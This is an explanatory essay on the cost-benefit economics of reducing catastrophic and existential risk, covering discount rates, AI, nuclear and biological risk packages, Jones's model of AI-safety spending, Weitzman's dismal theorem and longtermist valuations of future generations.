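A benefit of $1 million in ten years is worth about $508,000 now at a discount rate of 7%, and about $744,000 at 3%. If the benefit is a century away, the figures are roughly $1,150 and $52,000, so the choice of rate matters much more for distant benefits than for near ones. The White House office that reviews regulations has long told agencies to try both 3% and 7%. The higher rate reflects what the money could have earned in private investment, and the lower one is closer to the return that ordinary savers accept.

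Economists often build up a discount rate from its causes:

*r = δ + η × g*

Here *δ* is pure time preference, the extent to which people care less about a benefit because it comes later, *g* is the growth rate of consumption, and *η* measures how quickly an extra dollar loses its value as people get richer. If *δ* is 1%, *η* is 2 and consumption grows by 2% a year, the discount rate is 5%. The growth term makes sense for money, since an extra dollar means less to someone richer, but it fits lives less well, because people will also pay more to stay alive as they get richer. A careful analyst therefore raises the value of a statistical life over time or uses a lower discount rate.

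### The $400 billion package

Shulman and Thornley apply these tools to their ten-year package of American measures against AI, nuclear and biological risks. They count only American lives because they want an argument that governments can accept even if they have no special concern for future generations.

| Step | Figure |
|---|---|
| Cut in the chance of a catastrophe that kills at least 5 billion | 0.1 percentage points |
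| Chance that a given person dies in such a catastrophe | at least 5 in 9 |
| Cut in each American's risk of death | about 0.055 points |
| American population | 330 million |
| Expected American lives saved | 181,500 |
| Value at $7 million each | $1.27 trillion |
| Value today, after ten years at 7% | $646 billion |
| Cost | $400 billion |
| Benefit-cost ratio | 1.6 |

The 5 in 9 comes from 5 billion deaths in a world of fewer than 9 billion people. The package breaks even if it cuts the risk by about 0.06 percentage points, or by 0.05 with the unrounded cost of about $320 billion.

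Most of the other inputs are deliberately unfavourable. Seven million dollars is the bottom of the Department of Transportation's range, and 7% is the highest official discount rate. The calculation also places the whole cost on the first day and the whole benefit at the end of the decade. If both fell evenly across the ten years, discounting would shrink them equally and the ratio would be about 3.2. Shulman and Thornley's own preferred inputs, with the original timing, raise it much further:

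| Inputs | Benefit-cost ratio |
|---|---|
| Cautious case | 1.6 |
| Cut in risk of 0.5 points instead of 0.1 | about 8 |
| Also $11.8 million a life instead of $7 million | about 14 |
| Also a 3% discount rate instead of 7% | about 20 |

The official figures for life and time together account for a factor of 2.5, while the reduction in risk, for which no agency publishes a figure, accounts for a factor of five.

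The package also passes some stricter tests. Americans who are already alive would gain about 80% of the years of life it would save, and their share of the benefit is $517 billion. Health economists often value a year of healthy life instead of a whole life. At $100,000 a year, the benefit is $412 billion, slightly more than the cost. At $50,000, a threshold American researchers have often quoted for medical treatments, it would be about half the cost. Shulman and Thornley consider that threshold out of date and think many of the individual measures would pass it anyway.

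Most of the package's projected cost, roughly $300 billion, is for biological threats, and at most $20 billion is for AI and nuclear war, even though AI is the largest risk in the estimates Shulman and Thornley use. They start from the philosopher Toby Ord's estimates for the next century: 10% for AI, 5% for full-scale nuclear war and 3% for engineered pandemics. Spread evenly over time, these come to about 1.85% a decade, more than half of it from AI.

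On the cautious inputs, the biological measures would pay for themselves if they cut the pandemic risk of 0.3% a decade by about 0.046 percentage points, or 15%. The $10 billion for AI would need to cut the AI risk by only about 1/700. A government that doubted the package as a whole could still accept the AI portion if it believed $10 billion would have any noticeable effect.

The biological measures have separate support, though. COVID-19 cost the United States an estimated $16 trillion. If a pandemic that bad has a 1% chance of happening each year, lowering the chance to 0.8% is worth $32 billion a year, slightly more than the biological measures cost. This argument doesn't depend on forecasting an unprecedented disaster, but someone must still judge whether the measures would prevent a fifth of such pandemics.

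### One world in a thousand

Shulman and Thornley base the 0.1-point cut on a thought experiment in which the package saves at least one of a thousand worlds like ours. Counting worlds makes the probability easier to picture but adds no evidence for it. A reader unsure whether the cut is 0.1 points or 0.01 would be just as unsure whether the package saves one world in a thousand or one in ten thousand.

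On Ord's estimates, 18 or 19 of the thousand worlds suffer a catastrophe this decade, and the package has to save one of them. That looks like a low bar. Shulman and Thornley's preferred figure of 0.5 points would mean saving five, more than a quarter of those in danger, which is a much bolder claim.

Anyone who starts from a lower estimate of the risk needs the package to prevent a larger share of disasters. If the risk is spread evenly until 2100, the superforecasters' 2022 estimates of extinction or near-extinction from AI, nuclear weapons and engineered pathogens add up to about 0.06% a decade, or 0.6 worlds in a thousand. The package would have to prevent every one of these disasters to break even. The comparison is somewhat unfair, because a catastrophe that kills 5 billion people is likelier than one that leaves almost nobody alive. Still, someone who thinks the danger is small can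 reject the calculation without disputing any official figure.

Some protective work can do harm, so the thousand worlds should also include those in which the package does. If the package prevented a catastrophe in 1.2 worlds out of a thousand and caused one in 0.6, the net gain would be 0.6 worlds, just short of break-even.

### How much to spend on AI risk

Shulman and Thornley test one package at one price. The Stanford economist Charles Jones (2025), in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.’s Existential Risk?*, asks what share of national income it would be best to spend. Jones starts with a comparison to COVID-19, when Americans gave up economic activity worth almost 4% of GDP in the face of a disease that killed roughly 0.3% of those at risk.

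In the model, people live through a period of about ten years, at the end of which AI may kill everyone. They divide their income *y* between consumption *c* and safety *x* so as to maximise

*u(c) + (1 − δ(x)) × βV*, where *c + x = y*

Here *u(c)* is the satisfaction people get from consuming now, and *V* is the value of the rest of their lives, which *β* discounts. In this model *δ(x)* is the chance of extinction, which falls as people spend more. At the best level of spending, the last dollar does equal good either way:

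*u′(c) = −δ′(x) × βV*

The left side is the satisfaction lost by consuming a dollar less. The right side is the fall in risk that the dollar buys, multiplied by the value of later life. Economists call this a first-order condition. Jones rearranges it into a product of three factors, where *s* is the share of income that goes to safety:

*s / (1 − s) = effectiveness × risk × value of life*

Effectiveness is the percentage by which the risk falls when spending rises by 1%. Jones suggests that 0.01 is a plausible minimum and assumes a risk of 1%. He measures the value of life in years of consumption, so a life worth $10 million comes to about 180 years at $56,000 a year. Multiplying 0.01, 1% and 180 gives 1.8%.

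That shortcut is easy to follow, but its inputs are uncertain. In slides for a July 2025 conference, Jones got the same 1.8% by assuming that spending was ten times as effective and the risk a tenth as large.

The full model allows for diminishing returns. In the baseline case, the risk is 1%, spending can remove at most half of it, and spending one year's GDP would remove half of that removable part. The baseline also gives no weight to future generations. The optimal spending is 15.8% of GDP a year for ten years, which lowers the risk from 1% to 0.67%.

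| Change from the baseline | Best spending, share of GDP a year |
|---|---|
| None | 15.8% |
| Risk of 0.5% | 8.3% |
| Risk of 2% | 23.2% |
| Money can remove only a fifth of the risk | 5.9% |
| A year's GDP removes 20% of the removable risk | 7.2% |
| A year's GDP removes 80% of the removable risk | 12.5% |
| A life is worth $5 million | 8.3% |

Spending is lower when money does little to reduce risk, and also when it reduces risk very effectively, because people can then stop spending sooner. Spending a large share of GDP on protection therefore does not show that it is good value.

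Since nobody knows the inputs, Jones ran the model 10 million times with values drawn at random from wide ranges. The average best spending was 8.1% of GDP, and 65% of the runs called for at least 1%. In 33% of them, the best spending was zero. That happens when the first dollar does less good as safety than as consumption, which in the model is roughly when

*ξ × T × W < 1*

Here *ξ* is the share of the removable risk that spending a year's GDP would eliminate, *T* is the number of years before the danger arrives, and *W* is the fraction of a year's GDP that people would pay to eliminate all of the removable risk. In the baseline, their product is 0.5 × 10 × 0.6 = 3. If the risk were 0.1% instead of 1%, the product would fall to 0.3 and optimal spending in the model would be zero.

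In an article for Stanford's business school, Gilson (2026) reports that Jones has since simplified the conclusion to a recommendation to spend at least 1% of American GDP, or more than $310 billion a year.

The baseline result is hard to reconcile with the value of life used to derive it. With GDP of about $86,000 per person, spending 15.8% of it for ten years costs roughly $136,000 per person. This lowers each person's risk of death by 0.33 percentage points, which is worth about $33,000 at $10 million a life, or about a quarter of the cost.

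The cause appears to be a mismatch of units. The model measures spending in ten-year blocks of GDP but the value of life in single years of consumption, which makes safety look ten times cheaper than it is. With both in the same unit, the first dollar spent in the baseline case buys only about 42 cents' worth of safety, and the best amount to spend is zero. The risk would have to exceed roughly 2.4% for any spending to be worthwhile.

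The corrected model would still recommend spending about 8% of GDP a year if the risk were 5%. Jones cites a survey in which the median AI researcher gave 5% or 10%, depending on the question, although those estimates were not limited to the next ten years. The 1.8% shortcut also holds if it means 1.8% of a single year's GDP, which is around $560 billion in total and not far from the cost of Shulman and Thornley's package.

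After the correction, the two analyses differ mainly in how much they assume spending reduces risk, and neither bases its figure on a programme's measured results. On Jones's baseline assumptions, $400 billion would lower the risk from AI by about 0.0045 percentage points. Shulman and Thornley assume the same sum would reduce risk by more than 20 times as much, though their figure also covers nuclear and biological risks.

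In *Discussion of “How Much Should We Spend to Reduce AI’s Existential Risk?”*, the economist Danial Lashkari points out that it is unclear what the money would buy, and that most proposals for making AI safer also affect how fast companies develop it. Investment in AI was about 1% of American GDP when Lashkari wrote, so even Jones's minimum would have matched everything that firms were spending to build the technology. Much of the real sacrifice might be delay, which would not appear in a budget.

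Gan (2026), in *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, measures the resources devoted to safety in computing power instead. In one scenario, a developer moves computing power from its customers to safety research, with the largest shift at the start. Customers lose services equal to 11.5% of what they would have received during an 18-month period of rapid progress, and the chance of catastrophe falls from 25% to 14%. These figures depend on assumptions about how quickly safety research produces results, so they are more useful for understanding the choice than for deciding it.

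### When good projects compete

A budget office normally approves any project whose benefits exceed its costs. *Averting Catastrophes* (Martin and Pindyck, 2015) shows that this rule can fail when the projects are large compared with the whole economy.

In their simplest example, two disasters will certainly happen later unless someone prevents them, and each would halve consumption. Preventing either one costs 35% of consumption, both now and later. People strongly dislike poverty, so the model scores welfare as minus the sum of 1/*c* now and 1/*c* later, where *c* is consumption. A score closer to zero is better.

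| | Consumption now | Consumption later | Welfare |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prevent neither | 1 | 0.25 | −5.00 |
| Prevent one | 0.65 | 0.325 | −4.62 |
| Prevent both | 0.4225 | 0.4225 | −4.73 |

Each project costs 35% of consumption, and people would give up as much as 40% to prevent either disaster, so each is worth funding on its own. But paying for one project makes people poorer, so giving up another 35% would hurt more. They would then give up at most 33% of what they have left to prevent the remaining disaster, so the best choice is to prevent only one.

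In general, a planner has to compare every possible combination of projects, because taking the best project first and then looking for the next best can miss the best combination. Suppose that preventing disaster A costs a third of consumption and is worth half of it, while preventing either B or C costs a fifth and is worth three eighths. If a country could prevent only one, it should choose A. Preventing all three would be better than preventing only A, but preventing only B and C would be better still.

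Martin and Pindyck also apply the method to seven real threats, using what they describe as rough figures. With moderate aversion to risk (*η* = 2), it is best to prevent all of them except earthquakes and a climate catastrophe. With stronger aversion (*η* = 4), it becomes worthwhile to prevent the climate catastrophe, because it would be so severe, but not bioterrorism, storms or earthquakes. Yet preventing any one of those three passes a cost-benefit test on its own.

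The result matters for spending on the scale that Jones discusses. It hardly affects Shulman and Thornley's package, which would cost around 0.13% of American GDP a year and barely reduce the country's ability to pay for other things. It could matter again if many small programmes together cost several percent of GDP.

Other threats can also raise or lower the value of preventing a given one, depending on what they destroy. In the two-disaster example, people would pay 33% to prevent one disaster if it were the only threat, but 40% if the other were coming too, because they would expect to be poorer and to need the money more. With extinction risks, larger dangers elsewhere make each rescue worth less, because someone whom a programme saves from a pandemic may still die in a nuclear war.

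These models mostly treat a disaster as a loss of income. To include deaths, Martin and Pindyck convert them into lost consumption using the value of a statistical life. By this measure, losing a given share of the population is at least as bad as losing five times that share of consumption. In a later paper, *Welfare Costs of Catastrophes* (2020), they find that people would give up 10% or more of annual consumption to avoid major pandemics.

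### Weitzman's dismal theorem

Martin and Pindyck get finite answers only because they assume that extreme losses are rare enough. In a 2009 paper on catastrophic climate change, the Harvard economist Martin Weitzman considered what happens without that assumption. His result, which he called the dismal theorem, is that under certain conditions the expected benefit of giving up some consumption today to protect the future is infinite, and ordinary cost-benefit analysis cannot produce an answer.

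The conditions concern whether larger losses become unlikely faster than they become more harmful. Suppose that *η* is 2, so an extra dollar is worth 100 times as much to people whose consumption has fallen to a tenth. Suppose also that a fall to a tenth has a 1% chance, a fall to a hundredth has a 0.1% chance, and so on.

| Consumption falls to | Chance | Value of an extra dollar | Chance × value |
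|---|---|---|---|
| 1/10 | 1% | 100 | 1 |
| 1/100 | 0.1% | 10,000 | 10 |
| 1/1,000 | 0.01% | 1,000,000 | 100 |

The values in the last column keep growing, so their total has no limit. If each tenfold deeper loss were a thousand times less likely, the values would be 1, 0.1, 0.01 and so on, and their total would be about 1.1. Statisticians call the first pattern a fat tail. Weitzman argued that we should expect one whenever we learn about a danger from limited data, because we can't rule out that the worst outcomes are more likely than they seem.

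The Yale economist William Nordhaus replied that the theorem holds only if the tail is fat enough and the value of an extra dollar rises without limit as consumption approaches zero. The second condition implies that people would pay almost anything to avoid even the tiniest chance of losing everything, yet they accept such risks when they cross roads and board aeroplanes. Nordhaus also pointed out that societies can learn about a danger and change course before the worst happens.

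Nordhaus is right that the infinity comes from the assumptions. Weitzman did not recommend infinite spending, and accepted that limiting how bad a catastrophe can be would avoid the infinity. But he thought the answer would then depend heavily on the limit, which nobody knows how to set. Martin and Pindyck's figures illustrate the difficulty. People would give up 18% of consumption to prevent their climate catastrophe when *η* is 4, but when *η* is 5, the amount has no finite value.

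Shulman and Thornley avoid the infinity by putting a fixed price on each death. At $7 million a person, the deaths of all 330 million Americans would cost about $2,300 trillion, which is roughly 75 years of American GDP but still finite. This price sets the limit needed to solve Weitzman's problem, so their answer depends heavily on whether the price is right.

### Does extinction risk make people impatient?

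The discount rate may depend on the risk of extinction. In *The Paradox of Doom*, Growiec and Prettner (2025) study people who discount the future only because they may not live to see it. A selfish person with a yearly chance *m* of dying from other causes and a yearly chance *M* of dying with everyone else multiplies next year's benefits by (1 − *m*)(1 − *M*), and does not care which of the two happens.

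If people care about their descendants as much as themselves and births replace deaths, the family will still be there to enjoy a later benefit, so *m* drops out and the multiplier is 1 − *M*. Extinction would leave no descendants to benefit, so anyone who comes to believe that it is likelier should care less about the future, including the benefits of preventing extinction later on. Growiec and Prettner see this as one reason why societies invest so little in protection. They make an exception for cases where people are convinced that a measure will work, since the measure then lowers the risk that made them impatient.

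That exception covers most of the programmes a funder would consider, and the effect on the others is often small. If people raise their estimate of the yearly risk from 0.1% to 0.2%, a benefit ten years away loses about 1% of its value. But a measure that halves the risk would then save about twice as many lives. Jones's model includes both effects, and the best level of spending still rises with the risk. The paradox is stronger for slow programmes against other dangers. An asteroid catalogue that astronomers will finish around 2040 is worth less to someone who thinks AI may kill everyone by 2035.

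Ordinary impatience may be a larger obstacle. Growiec and Prettner cite a review of experiments in which adults discounted the future by about 33% a year on average. At that rate, the $1.27 trillion benefit of Shulman and Thornley's package would be worth only $73 billion today. Governments use lower rates partly because they do not want policy to reflect this impatience.

### Pricing everyone's death

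All these calculations take a price from small, separate risks, such as those of a dangerous job, and apply it to an event that would kill most people or everyone. That price may not apply to so large a risk. Someone who pays $1,000 to avoid a 1 in 10,000 chance of death will not necessarily pay $1 million to avoid a 1 in 10 chance, because few people have $1 million.

This worry has little force against Shulman and Thornley. Their package lowers each American's risk by 5.5 in 10,000 over a decade, or about 1 in 20,000 a year, which is well within the range that economists have measured. It would cost each American about $120 a year. The worry has more force against Jones's argument, which starts from the $100,000 that the standard price implies for avoiding a 1% risk. That sum exceeds a year's GDP per person. The full model allows for this by making each further sacrifice of consumption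 more painful.

Chevalier argues that the loss of everyone may not equal the sum of the individual losses. It could be smaller, because part of what people pay to stay alive may be for the sake of those who would mourn or depend on them, and extinction would leave no such people. It could also be greater, because people care about their children, their country and work that others will continue. The second view is supported by Growiec and Prettner's model, in which extinction is just as bad as one's own death for a selfish person and worse for anyone who cares about descendants. Shulman and Thornley note that some official guidance places a higher value on avoiding death from cancer than on avoiding death in an accident, because cancer is a more unpleasant way to die. They think avoiding starvation in a nuclear winter should be given a higher value for the same reason.

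Chevalier also looks for evidence in what governments actually spend, using asteroids as the test. The calculation goes as follows:

| Step | Chevalier's figure |
|---|---|
| Yearly risk of an impact fatal to the United States or a large part of it | 2.4 in a million |
| Share of that risk removed by American spending since 2015 | half |
| Cut in risk over ten years | 12 in a million |
| Expected American lives saved, out of 340 million | about 4,100 |
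| Cost | $3 billion |
| Implied value of a life | about $0.75 million |

That is a tenth of the $7.5 million benchmark that Chevalier takes from Jones. If Americans valued protection from extinction at the official rate, their government should have spent far more on protecting against asteroids.

The figure is sensitive to its assumptions. About two fifths of the risk in the first row comes from asteroids that would destroy a city, which would each kill far fewer than 340 million people. Astronomers had also found most of the very large asteroids before 2015, so later spending probably removed much less than half of the danger from them. If that spending removed a twentieth of the total risk, the implied value of a life would be about $7.4 million, almost exactly the benchmark.

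Low spending would not prove that people place a low value on survival. Most Americans support asteroid defence, and Chevalier suggests that they may press for too little of it because tiny probabilities are hard to judge. Free-riding between countries may also keep spending down.

On the cautious inputs, Shulman and Thornley's package is worth funding only if a life is valued at about $4.3 million or more, so a moderate discount for collective death would defeat the case for it. On their preferred inputs, the threshold is just under $0.6 million, so the package would pass even at Chevalier's $0.75 million. Most of the difference between the two thresholds comes from the assumed cut in risk, which surveys of what people will pay for safety do not measure.

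## Deciding how to count future generations

Shulman and Thornley count only the lives of Americans, most of whom are already alive. Extinction would also prevent all later births, and counting those lives makes the loss thousands of times larger. Much of the case for longtermism, the view that improving the long-run future is a leading moral priority, depends on this larger loss. Some critics deny that unborn people should count, while others accept that they do but think longtermists miscalculate the loss.

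### Ten quadrillion years of life

In *Existential Risk and Cost-Effective Biosecurity*, Millett and Snyder-Beattie (2017) consider a $250 billion programme that would bring every country's health system up to minimum international standards and keep it there for a century. The World Bank expected such standards to prevent at least a fifth of pandemics. Millett and Snyder-Beattie assume the programme would cut extinction risk by only 1% in relative terms, because anyone trying to kill everybody would design a pathogen to defeat ordinary medicine.

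Without a catastrophe, they suppose, 10 billion people would live on Earth for another 1.6 million years, about as long as *Homo erectus* lasted. That comes to 1.6 × 10^16 years of life, which they round down to 10^16, or 10 quadrillion. The price of each is

*cost per life-year = C / (N × L × R)*

Here *C* is the $250 billion, *N* is the number of biological extinctions expected per century, *L* is the 10^16 life-years and *R* is the 1% cut. Nobody knows *N*, so the paper estimates it in three ways.

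| Basis for the risk | Extinctions expected per century | Cost per life-year |
|---|---|---|
| Survey at a 2008 conference | 0.0005 to 0.02 | $0.13 to $5 |
| Accidents and misuse in virus research | 0.0000016 to 0.00008 | $31 to $1,600 |
| Power laws for attacks and wars | 0.00005 to 0.00014 | $18 to $50 |

On the higher figure for virus research, the chance of extinction over the century is 0.008%. Removing a hundredth of that risk lowers the chance of extinction by 8 in 10 million. Multiplying this reduction by 10^16 future life-years gives 8 billion expected life-years saved, at about $31 each. The 0.008% depends on a guess that one laboratory-made pandemic in 10,000 would end humanity, a figure Millett and Snyder-Beattie admit is somewhat arbitrary.

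When the calculation is repeated with a discount rate of 5% a year, distant generations lose nearly all their weight. The survey's estimates then give a cost of $1,300 to $52,000 per life-year, still less than the $100,000 that rich countries often accept in health care. The other two methods give between $190,000 and $16 million. Unless the risk is close to the survey's estimates, the programme is good value only for someone who gives distant lives a great deal of weight.

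The economist Jason Matheny had already applied similar reasoning to asteroids. In *Reducing the Risk of Human Extinction*, Matheny (2007) put the cost of preventing an extinction-level impact at about $2.50 per life-year. A small reduction in risk is enough to reach that figure because 1.6 × 10^16 life-years are at stake. A $20 billion system that halved a one-in-a-million risk would save 8 billion life-years in expectation, at $2.50 each.

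Newberry (2021), in *How cost-effective are efforts to detect near-Earth-objects?*, evaluated the actual search for asteroids, which had cost about $600 million, rather than Matheny's hypothetical system. Before the search, the chance that an asteroid 1 to 10 kilometres across would hit Earth within a century was about 1 in 5,000. Newberry assumes that such an impact would kill 1.9 billion people and that early warning gives a 1 in 20 chance of preventing those deaths. Under these assumptions, the search saved 19,000 expected lives, at about $31,600 each.

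To estimate the effect on future generations, Newberry considers asteroids of 10 kilometres or more. The chance of an impact within a century was 1 in 1.5 million, and Newberry gives such an impact a 1% chance of ending humanity. If 10^14 people would otherwise live on Earth in the future, the telescopes cost $18,000 per life saved. Including these hundred trillion unborn people lowers the cost per life by less than half, because asteroids that might kill everyone are so rare. If humanity would instead settle the solar system and number 10^27, each dollar saved about 500 million lives. The two estimates differ only in their guess about where people will live.

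### A danger that returns every century

People who survive one catastrophe remain exposed to the next. The philosopher David Thorstad turns this into an objection in *High risk, low reward* (2023). Suppose each century of human life is worth *v*, carries the same risk *r* of extinction, and counts only if humanity survives it. The chance of surviving one century is 1 − *r*, the chance of surviving two is (1 − *r*)², and so on. The expected value of the future is the sum

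*v(1 − r) + v(1 − r)² + v(1 − r)³ + … = v(1 − r) / r*

At a risk of 20% a century, the future is worth only four centuries like this one. At 0.1%, it is worth 999.

Now suppose that a programme cuts this century's risk by a fraction *f* and leaves later centuries as dangerous as before. It raises the chance of surviving this century by *fr*. Survival is worth *v* for the century itself and *v*(1 − *r*)/*r* for everything after it, which add up to *v*/*r*. The gain is

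*fr × v/r = fv*

Halving this century's risk gains half a century's worth of value, whether that risk is 20% or 2%. At the higher risk, the programme is more likely to prevent a catastrophe, but the future it protects is expected to be shorter. Even eliminating this century's risk would gain only *v*, the value of one century.

Thorstad then tries assumptions that favour longtermism. If the value of a century grows in proportion to time, the gain rises to *fv*/*r*, so a 10% cut in a 20% risk is worth half a century instead of a tenth of one. If value grows with the square of time, the same cut is worth 4.5 centuries. If value does not grow but the risk falls by 10% in every future century, the gain is five ninths of a century. If the risk were 0.2% instead of 20%, a 10% cut would be worth about 50,000 centuries under squared growth. People who argue that existential risk is very high may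 therefore be weakening the case for protection.

A programme can be cheap per life-year even if its gain is less than astronomical. If 10 billion people are alive throughout a century, *v* is 10^12 life-years, so a $250 billion programme that cut *all* existential risk this century by 1% would cost $25 per life-year. Millett and Snyder-Beattie's programme costs more per life-year because it reduces only the biological part of the risk.

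In *Three mistakes in the moral mathematics of existential risk* (2023), Thorstad reworks their figures. Their estimate of 10^16 life-years requires 10,000 centuries without any other catastrophe. If there is instead a constant risk *r* per century, surviving this century is worth only 1/*r* centuries, so every cost in their table rises by a factor of 10,000 × *r*. The factor is 100 if the total risk is 1% a century and 2,000 if it is 20%.

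| Basis for the biological risk | No later risk | Total risk of 1% a century | Total risk of 20% a century |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conference survey | $0.13 to $5 | $25 to $500 | $250 to $10,000 |
| Virus research | $31 to $1,600 | $3,100 to $160,000 | $63,000 to $3.1 million |
| Power laws | $18 to $50 | $1,800 to $5,000 | $36,000 to $100,000 |

These figures use the survey's original lower estimate of 0.0005, which Thorstad's table misprints as 0.005. The $25 figure assumes a biological risk of 1%, since biological risk cannot exceed total risk. Every figure in the last column is above $100 per life-year, Thorstad's rough benchmark for the best work in global health.

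Thorstad also accuses Bostrom of confusing the risk in one century with the cumulative risk over the whole future. Bostrom argued that Earth could support 10^16 more lives over the next billion years, so lowering existential risk by a millionth of a percentage point would be worth 100 million lives. This follows only if the people the programme saves have descendants throughout the full billion years. If the risk in each century is *r*, the chance of surviving 10 million centuries is (1 − *r*)^10,000,000, which exceeds one in 100 million only if *r* is below about 2 in a million. The risk in every century would have to be roughly 100,000 times lower than 20%.

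Bostrom's figure assumes a safe future, but the present generation need not make all those centuries safe itself. If the survivors of this century have a 1% chance of lasting a billion years, the figure falls from 100 million lives to 1 million, which is still a large benefit from so small a reduction in risk.

### Will the danger pass?

Longtermists usually reply that the risk is high now and will later fall. Carl Sagan called the present the time of perils, because people have acquired the power to destroy themselves before learning to control it. Suppose the risk stays at *r* for *N* centuries, including this one, and then drops permanently to *q*. Cutting this century's risk by *f* now gains

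*fv[1 − (1 − r)^N] + fr(1 − r)^(N−1) × v(1 − q)/q*

The first term covers the dangerous period and is never more than *fv*. The second is the added chance of reaching safety, multiplied by the value of the safe future. With a 20% risk during the dangerous period, a 10% cut this century is worth the following number of centuries:

| Later risk per century | 2 dangerous centuries | 5 | 10 | 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
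| 1% | 1.6 | 0.9 | 0.4 | 0.1 |
| 0.1% | 16 | 8.3 | 2.8 | 0.4 |
| 0.01% | 160 | 82 | 27 | 3 |

The reply works only if the dangerous period is short and the later risk is very low. If the risk is 20% per century for twenty centuries, humanity has only about a 1% chance of reaching safety, so reducing the risk in the first century achieves little.

Thorstad doubts the usual reasons for expecting such a fall in risk. Sagan and Ord hope that humanity will grow wiser, for example by acting together. But a country with a twentieth of the world's people would have at most 20 times as much reason to prevent a catastrophe if it cared about everyone rather than only its own people, and the risk must fall by much more than that. The economist Leopold Aschenbrenner argues that richer societies gain less from extra consumption and will therefore spend more on safety. Thorstad answers that the main dangers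 come from new technology, but Aschenbrenner's model does not treat technology as the source of risk and assumes that societies spend wisely. Settling other planets would mostly protect against natural hazards. Ord puts the existential risk from these at 1 in 10,000 this century, compared with one in six for all existential risk.

Thorstad sets aside the suggestion that advanced AI could end the danger by managing the other risks. For anyone who expects such systems within decades, that is probably the strongest argument that the time of perils will be short, though it assumes that humanity survives their arrival.

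These doubts lower the probability of a safe future, but even a small probability can dominate the calculation. Suppose there is a 90% chance that the risk stays at 20% per century forever and a 10% chance that it falls to 0.01% after this century. Surviving this century is then worth 0.9 × 5 + 0.1 × 10,000, or about 1,000 centuries, and cutting this century's risk by *f* gains about 200*fv*. *Extinction risk and longtermism*, a reply to Thorstad, quotes the philosopher Nick Beckstead's view that it would be overconfident to give humanity either a very high or a very low chance of lasting a billion years. Thorstad's low values require near-certainty that the danger will continue, and arguments about future technology can hardly justify that.

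### Effects that fade

A funder also has to know that an action today will still make a difference in the distant future. Human societies may be too chaotic to predict that far ahead, and there are few historical examples of people correctly predicting the effects of their choices even a few centuries later. In *The Epistemic Challenge to Longtermism*, Tarsney tries to measure how much this unpredictability matters.

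The Global Priorities Institute's *Summary* of the paper compares two ways to spend $1 million. Spending it on public health in poor countries yields 10,000 years of healthy life. Spending it on pandemic prevention research slightly raises the chance that humanity will survive. Later events may cancel that effect. For instance, another catastrophe might kill the descendants of the people the research saved. If such an event has a constant yearly chance *r*, the chance that the effect lasts *t* years is about *e*^(−*rt*). If *r* is 0.1%, that chance is 37% after 1,000 years and less than 0.005% after 10,000.

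In the version that Thorstad examines, people begin settling other stars after a thousand years, spreading in all directions at a tenth of the speed of light. The number of stars they reach grows roughly with the cube of time, while the chance that the effect persists shrinks exponentially at a yearly rate *r*. Multiplying the two and summing over time gives a value roughly proportional to 1/*r*⁴, so doubling *r* makes the research about a sixteenth as valuable. Pandemic research beats public health if *r* is below 0.0135% a year, or about 1.3% a century. At that rate, an effect lasts about 7,400 years on average.

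Thorstad objects that settlers would probably fill one planet before moving to the next. If each colony took a thousand years to become crowded, and the next star were five light-years away, expansion would be 20 times slower. Pandemic research would then be the better choice only if *r* were below about 0.145% a century.

The model allows for a time of perils, because Tarsney assumes a constant *r* only after the first thousand years. Tarsney also chose cautious values for how far spending can reduce existential risk and for how many people the future might hold. But the favourable result depends on people settling other star systems. A funder who thinks that unlikely has to decide how much weight to give a small chance of an enormous future.

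### Tiny chances of vast futures

A calculation that simply multiplies probability by value gives tiny chances of vast populations almost unlimited weight. Someone who thinks there is a one-in-a-billion chance that people will fill the solar system with 10^27 lives must still add 10^18 to the expected number of future people. That is 10,000 times Newberry's estimate for Earth, so the remote scenario determines the value of every programme. Settling the Milky Way is even less likely, but it could outweigh that scenario in turn, since Thorstad cites an estimate of 10^36 lives for the galaxy. A far-fetched project could therefore rank above any charity if its backers claimed it would lead to enough future people.

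Philosophers call this willingness to stake everything on tiny chances fanaticism. One remedy is to ignore probabilities below some threshold. But if Shulman and Thornley's $400 billion package has a 1 in 1,000 chance of preventing a catastrophe, and that chance is divided equally among grants of $1 million, each grant has about a 1 in 400 million chance of preventing it. A funder who ignored chances that small would reject every grant in a package it would accept as a whole.

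Another remedy is to let additional lives count for less once there are enough of them, so that total value has a ceiling. The drawback is that the importance of saving a million people could then depend on how many people lived in ancient times.

The worry about acting on tiny probabilities is a weak objection to a government programme that lowers existential risk by one basis point (0.01 percentage points), since people fasten seat belts against smaller chances on every journey. It applies much more strongly to a small grant whose estimated benefit comes mostly from future populations in distant galaxies.

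### Counting only people who exist

All these estimates assume that creating a happy life is as good as giving someone who already exists the same amount of extra happy life. People who reject this often point out that nobody suffers from never having been born. On a person-affecting view, an outcome is worse only if it is worse for someone. In the simplest version of this view, only people alive now count.

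Lewis (2018), in *The person-affecting value of existential risk reduction*, calculates what protection is worth on that version. Like Millett and Snyder-Beattie, Lewis assumes a 1% relative reduction in risk, but across all extinction risks and at a cost of $1 billion a year.

| Step | Figure |
|---|---|
| People alive in 2018 | 7.6 billion |
| Average years each would lose | 32.5 |
| Life-years lost in an extinction | 247 billion |
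| Yearly risk of extinction | 0.01% |
| Cut in that risk for $1 billion | a hundredth, or 1 in a million |
| Expected life-years saved | 247,000 |
| Cost per life-year | about $4,000 |

Lewis then replaced the fixed inputs with ranges, which gave about 330,000 expected life-years at an average cost of $9,200 each, within a range of $1,500 to $26,000. Dividing $1 billion by 330,000 gives a lower cost of about $3,000 per life-year, probably because averaging the cost per life-year across cases gives extra weight to those where the money achieves least. A funder who wants to save the most expected life-years should use the $3,000 figure.

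Lewis concludes that protection is unlikely to be the best use of money on such a view, because the best global health programmes save life-years more cheaply, but that it compares well with health care in rich countries. This result depends more on the assumption that $1 billion would remove 1% of the risk than on the philosophy. If it removed 10%, the cost per life-year would fall tenfold.

Other person-affecting views are harder to apply. Some people would count only those who will exist regardless of what we do. Carl Shulman replied to Lewis that small disturbances today change who is conceived later, so hardly any particular future person meets that condition. Another commenter noted that many defenders of person-affecting views give weight to future misery but none to future happiness. On such a view, extinction could be an improvement because it would prevent the misery. Lewis's estimate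 does not cover such views.

How much difference it makes to count future people depends on how long humanity would otherwise last. On Millett and Snyder-Beattie's figures, counting them makes extinction about 40,000 times worse than counting only the people in Lewis's table. With Thorstad's constant risk of 20% a century, surviving this century is worth 5 × 10^12 life-years, only about 20 times as much as the lives of people now alive.

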